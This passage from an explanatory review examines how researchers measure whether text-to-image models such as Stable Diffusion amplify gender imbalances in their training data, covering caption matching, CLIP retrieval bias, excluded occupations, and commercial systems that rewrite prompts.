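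These figures conflict with other counts for the same model. Gupta and Brown found that women made up 17–24% of the teachers and 30–48% of the hair stylists that version 1.5 generated. *The Bias Amplification Paradox* reports 58–87% women among that version's teachers and at least 95% among its hairdressers. Both studies used short prompts that don't mention gender. The difference may come from the labelling, because Gupta and Brown's classifier was set to return a label even when it found no face, whereas the earlier team kept only images with a single face and a confident label. But when one of the two researchers checked 50 of Gupta and Brown's labels by hand, only two were wrong, so the conflict remains unexplained.

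Even with perfect labels, comparison with this baseline cannot show whether the model added a skew or copied it from its training data. The workforce figure can also be hard to choose. Gupta and Brown use 46% women for "cleaner", which combines about 29% for janitors and 89% for maids and housekeepers.

### Training images that look like the prompt

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with images from LAION-5B. For each of about 150 occupations, they used CLIP to find training images that closely matched the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation. The searches returned 1.83 million images in total. They then generated 250 images per occupation from the same prompt and labelled both sets with the same gender classifier.

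The output was further from an even split than the training images in 56% of occupations, closer to it in 22%, and within four percentage points of the training images in the other 22%. Some of these classifications must be wrong, because with 250 images, a model that exactly reproduced an 80/20 split would differ from it by more than four points about 11% of the time by chance. That is too rare to explain why 78% of the occupations differed by more than four points.

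A more serious concern is that Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to search for the training images. They found that CLIP places pictures of men closer to engineering than pictures of women, so the search may miss photographs of female engineers. Suppose women appear in 25% of the training photographs of engineers but in only 10% of those CLIP finds. A model that generates 10% women would then seem to reproduce its training data, although it had cut women's share by more than half. The team set a low threshold for a match to limit this problem.

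A search by appearance also does not account for what the model learned from the captions. A photograph of a woman in a firefighter's uniform might have the caption "Maria at the summer fair". The search could include this photograph, but the model does not learn from it to connect the word "firefighter" with women.

### Training images whose captions name the occupation

*The Bias Amplification Paradox* uses captions instead. For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation's name. They wrote four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and one of the person at work. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each prompt. They used CLIP to label gender in both sets, and its labels matched the majority of human raters on 98% of a 200-image sample.

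At first, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. The team then made the training captions more like the prompts by removing captions that revealed gender through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name, and by picking the 500 captions closest in wording to the prompt.

| Training captions used | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt | Average of all four prompts |
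|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| No gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Closest in wording to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

With both restrictions, about a third of the apparent amplification remained. The remainder was statistically distinguishable from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts but not for the other two. Version 1.5 gave similar results.

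**Why gender words matter.** People often mention gender when it is unusual. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that revealed the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. If these rates apply to the 500 sampled images, of which 17.6% show women, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All captions that mention a mechanic | 88 | 412 | 17.6% |
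| Captions that reveal gender | 60 | 124 | 33% |
| Captions that do not | 28 | 288 | 9% |

A text-to-image model learns which images go with which captions. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions in the last row, so a model that reproduced its training data exactly would generate about 9% women. Compared with women's share across all the captions, that model would seem to have halved it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 1.6% women with the "face" prompt, so the mismatch between the prompt and the full set of captions explains a little over half of the 16-point fall.

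Training captions that contain "president" often refer to the head of a company, club or charity, but when a prompt asks only for a president, the model generates a national leader, often an American one. Restricting the comparison to captions close to the prompt excludes many of the company, club and charity presidents, as well as captions that hint at gender through clothing or activities.

Seshadri and colleagues also used the original training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because 59.5% of the captions indicate gender and the model's images matched that gender 98% of the time. The captions without gender words are the better test, and for them average amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Guidance and the number of sampling steps also affect the group shares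 in Stable Diffusion's output, so some of the remaining amplification may come from the sampler.

### Occupations missing from the average

All of these averages leave out occupations whose gender majority switched. A majority can switch only by losing share, so this exclusion removes large losses and no gains. The paper lists the shares for every occupation in the first, unrestricted comparison, so the excluded occupations can be added back. The table shows the training majority's average gain, in points, with and without them.

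| Prompt | Occupations that switched | Gain without them | Gain over all 62 | Average share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 14 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 45% |
| Portrait | 16 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29% |
| Smiling | 16 | 10.8 | 0.6 | 45% |
| At work | 20 | 11.7 | −1.0 | 46% |

Over all 62 occupations, the training majority gained an average of 1.6 points across the four prompts, compared with 12.57 when the exclusion rule was applied. Most of the apparent amplification therefore depends on that rule, even before captions are matched.

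The average change is small even though the model changed the gender shares within individual occupations. With the "face" prompt, the majority's share grew in 41 of the 62 occupations, but large reversals in a smaller number cancelled most of those gains. Women made up 30% of surgeons in the training images and 83% in the generated images. Among supervisors, their share fell from 65% to 18%.

Results for the "portrait" prompt differ from those for the other three. Averaged across occupations, women made up 45% of the training images but 29% of the generated portraits. Their share fell from 31% to 13% in occupations where men were the majority, and from 70% to 56% in those where women were. This shift towards men in both groups suggests a bias towards men more than amplification of the majority gender. Because men were the majority in 39 of the 62 occupations, such a bias raises the average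 amplification.

The paper does not list each occupation's training share after caption matching, so readers cannot repeat this calculation for the 4.35-point result from the published tables. The set of excluded occupations may also change between comparisons, since it depends on which training images are used.

### Correlation across thousands of words

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) extended the caption approach from 62 occupations to thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". They first labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection than LAION-5B. For each word, they calculated the share of women among training images whose captions contain it, and compared that with the share in 100 images from each of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

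The training shares predicted 64% of the variation in the first model's output and 63% in the second's. This is strong evidence that a model's associations between words and gender largely follow its data, even though the labels come from a related dataset, not the one the models were trained on.

The correlation between training shares and output shares does not measure amplification. A model that doubled every distance from an even split, turning 60% into 70% and 70% into 90%, would still produce a perfect correlation. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between men's share of generated images and their share of the US workforce, but the generators it tested still enlarged the workforce's imbalances, more so in stereotypically male professions.

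The LAION-400M comparison also includes captions that reveal gender, so it has the same mismatch as the first comparison in *The Bias Amplification Paradox*. Because the labels cover the whole collection, researchers could repeat the LAION-400M comparison without those captions and report the signed change for every word, including words whose majority gender switches.

### Commercial systems and rewritten prompts

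Outsiders usually have access only to the output of commercial systems. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026, generating 3,200 images from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people appeared white in both systems, but Gemini produced more women than men and GPT more men than women. Balestri treats both systems as black boxes, so the results show what each produces by default but not whether it amplified, reduced or reproduced imbalance in its training data.

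Gupta and Brown also made a small comparison with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, using five occupations. Men made up 68.5% of its images and 84.5% of the Stable Diffusion models' images. The comparison favours GPT-image-1 because the team chose the occupations in which the Stable Diffusion models had been most stereotyped.

A company can also change each group's share of the output after training. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's DALL·E showed people of varied skin tones and genders for occupations, and attributed this to its safeguards against stereotypes. OpenAI had described filtering and balancing the training data but had not fully disclosed how the safeguards worked. *Fair Diffusion* demonstrates a method that needs no new training. For each image, the method randomly chooses whether to steer generation towards a woman or a man. This brought the output close to an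 even split for most occupations.

Rewriting the prompt can have the same effect. Suppose a model generates 5% women when asked for a programmer, and the system secretly adds "female" to half of the requests and "male" to the other half. If the model follows these words 98% of the time, as Stable Diffusion did with its training captions, women will make up 50% of the output. The result would be the same if the model generated 1% or 40% women without the added words. To find out what such a model learned, a researcher would need to switch the rewriting off, or to see the rewritten prompts and compare each with training captions that contain the same gender words.
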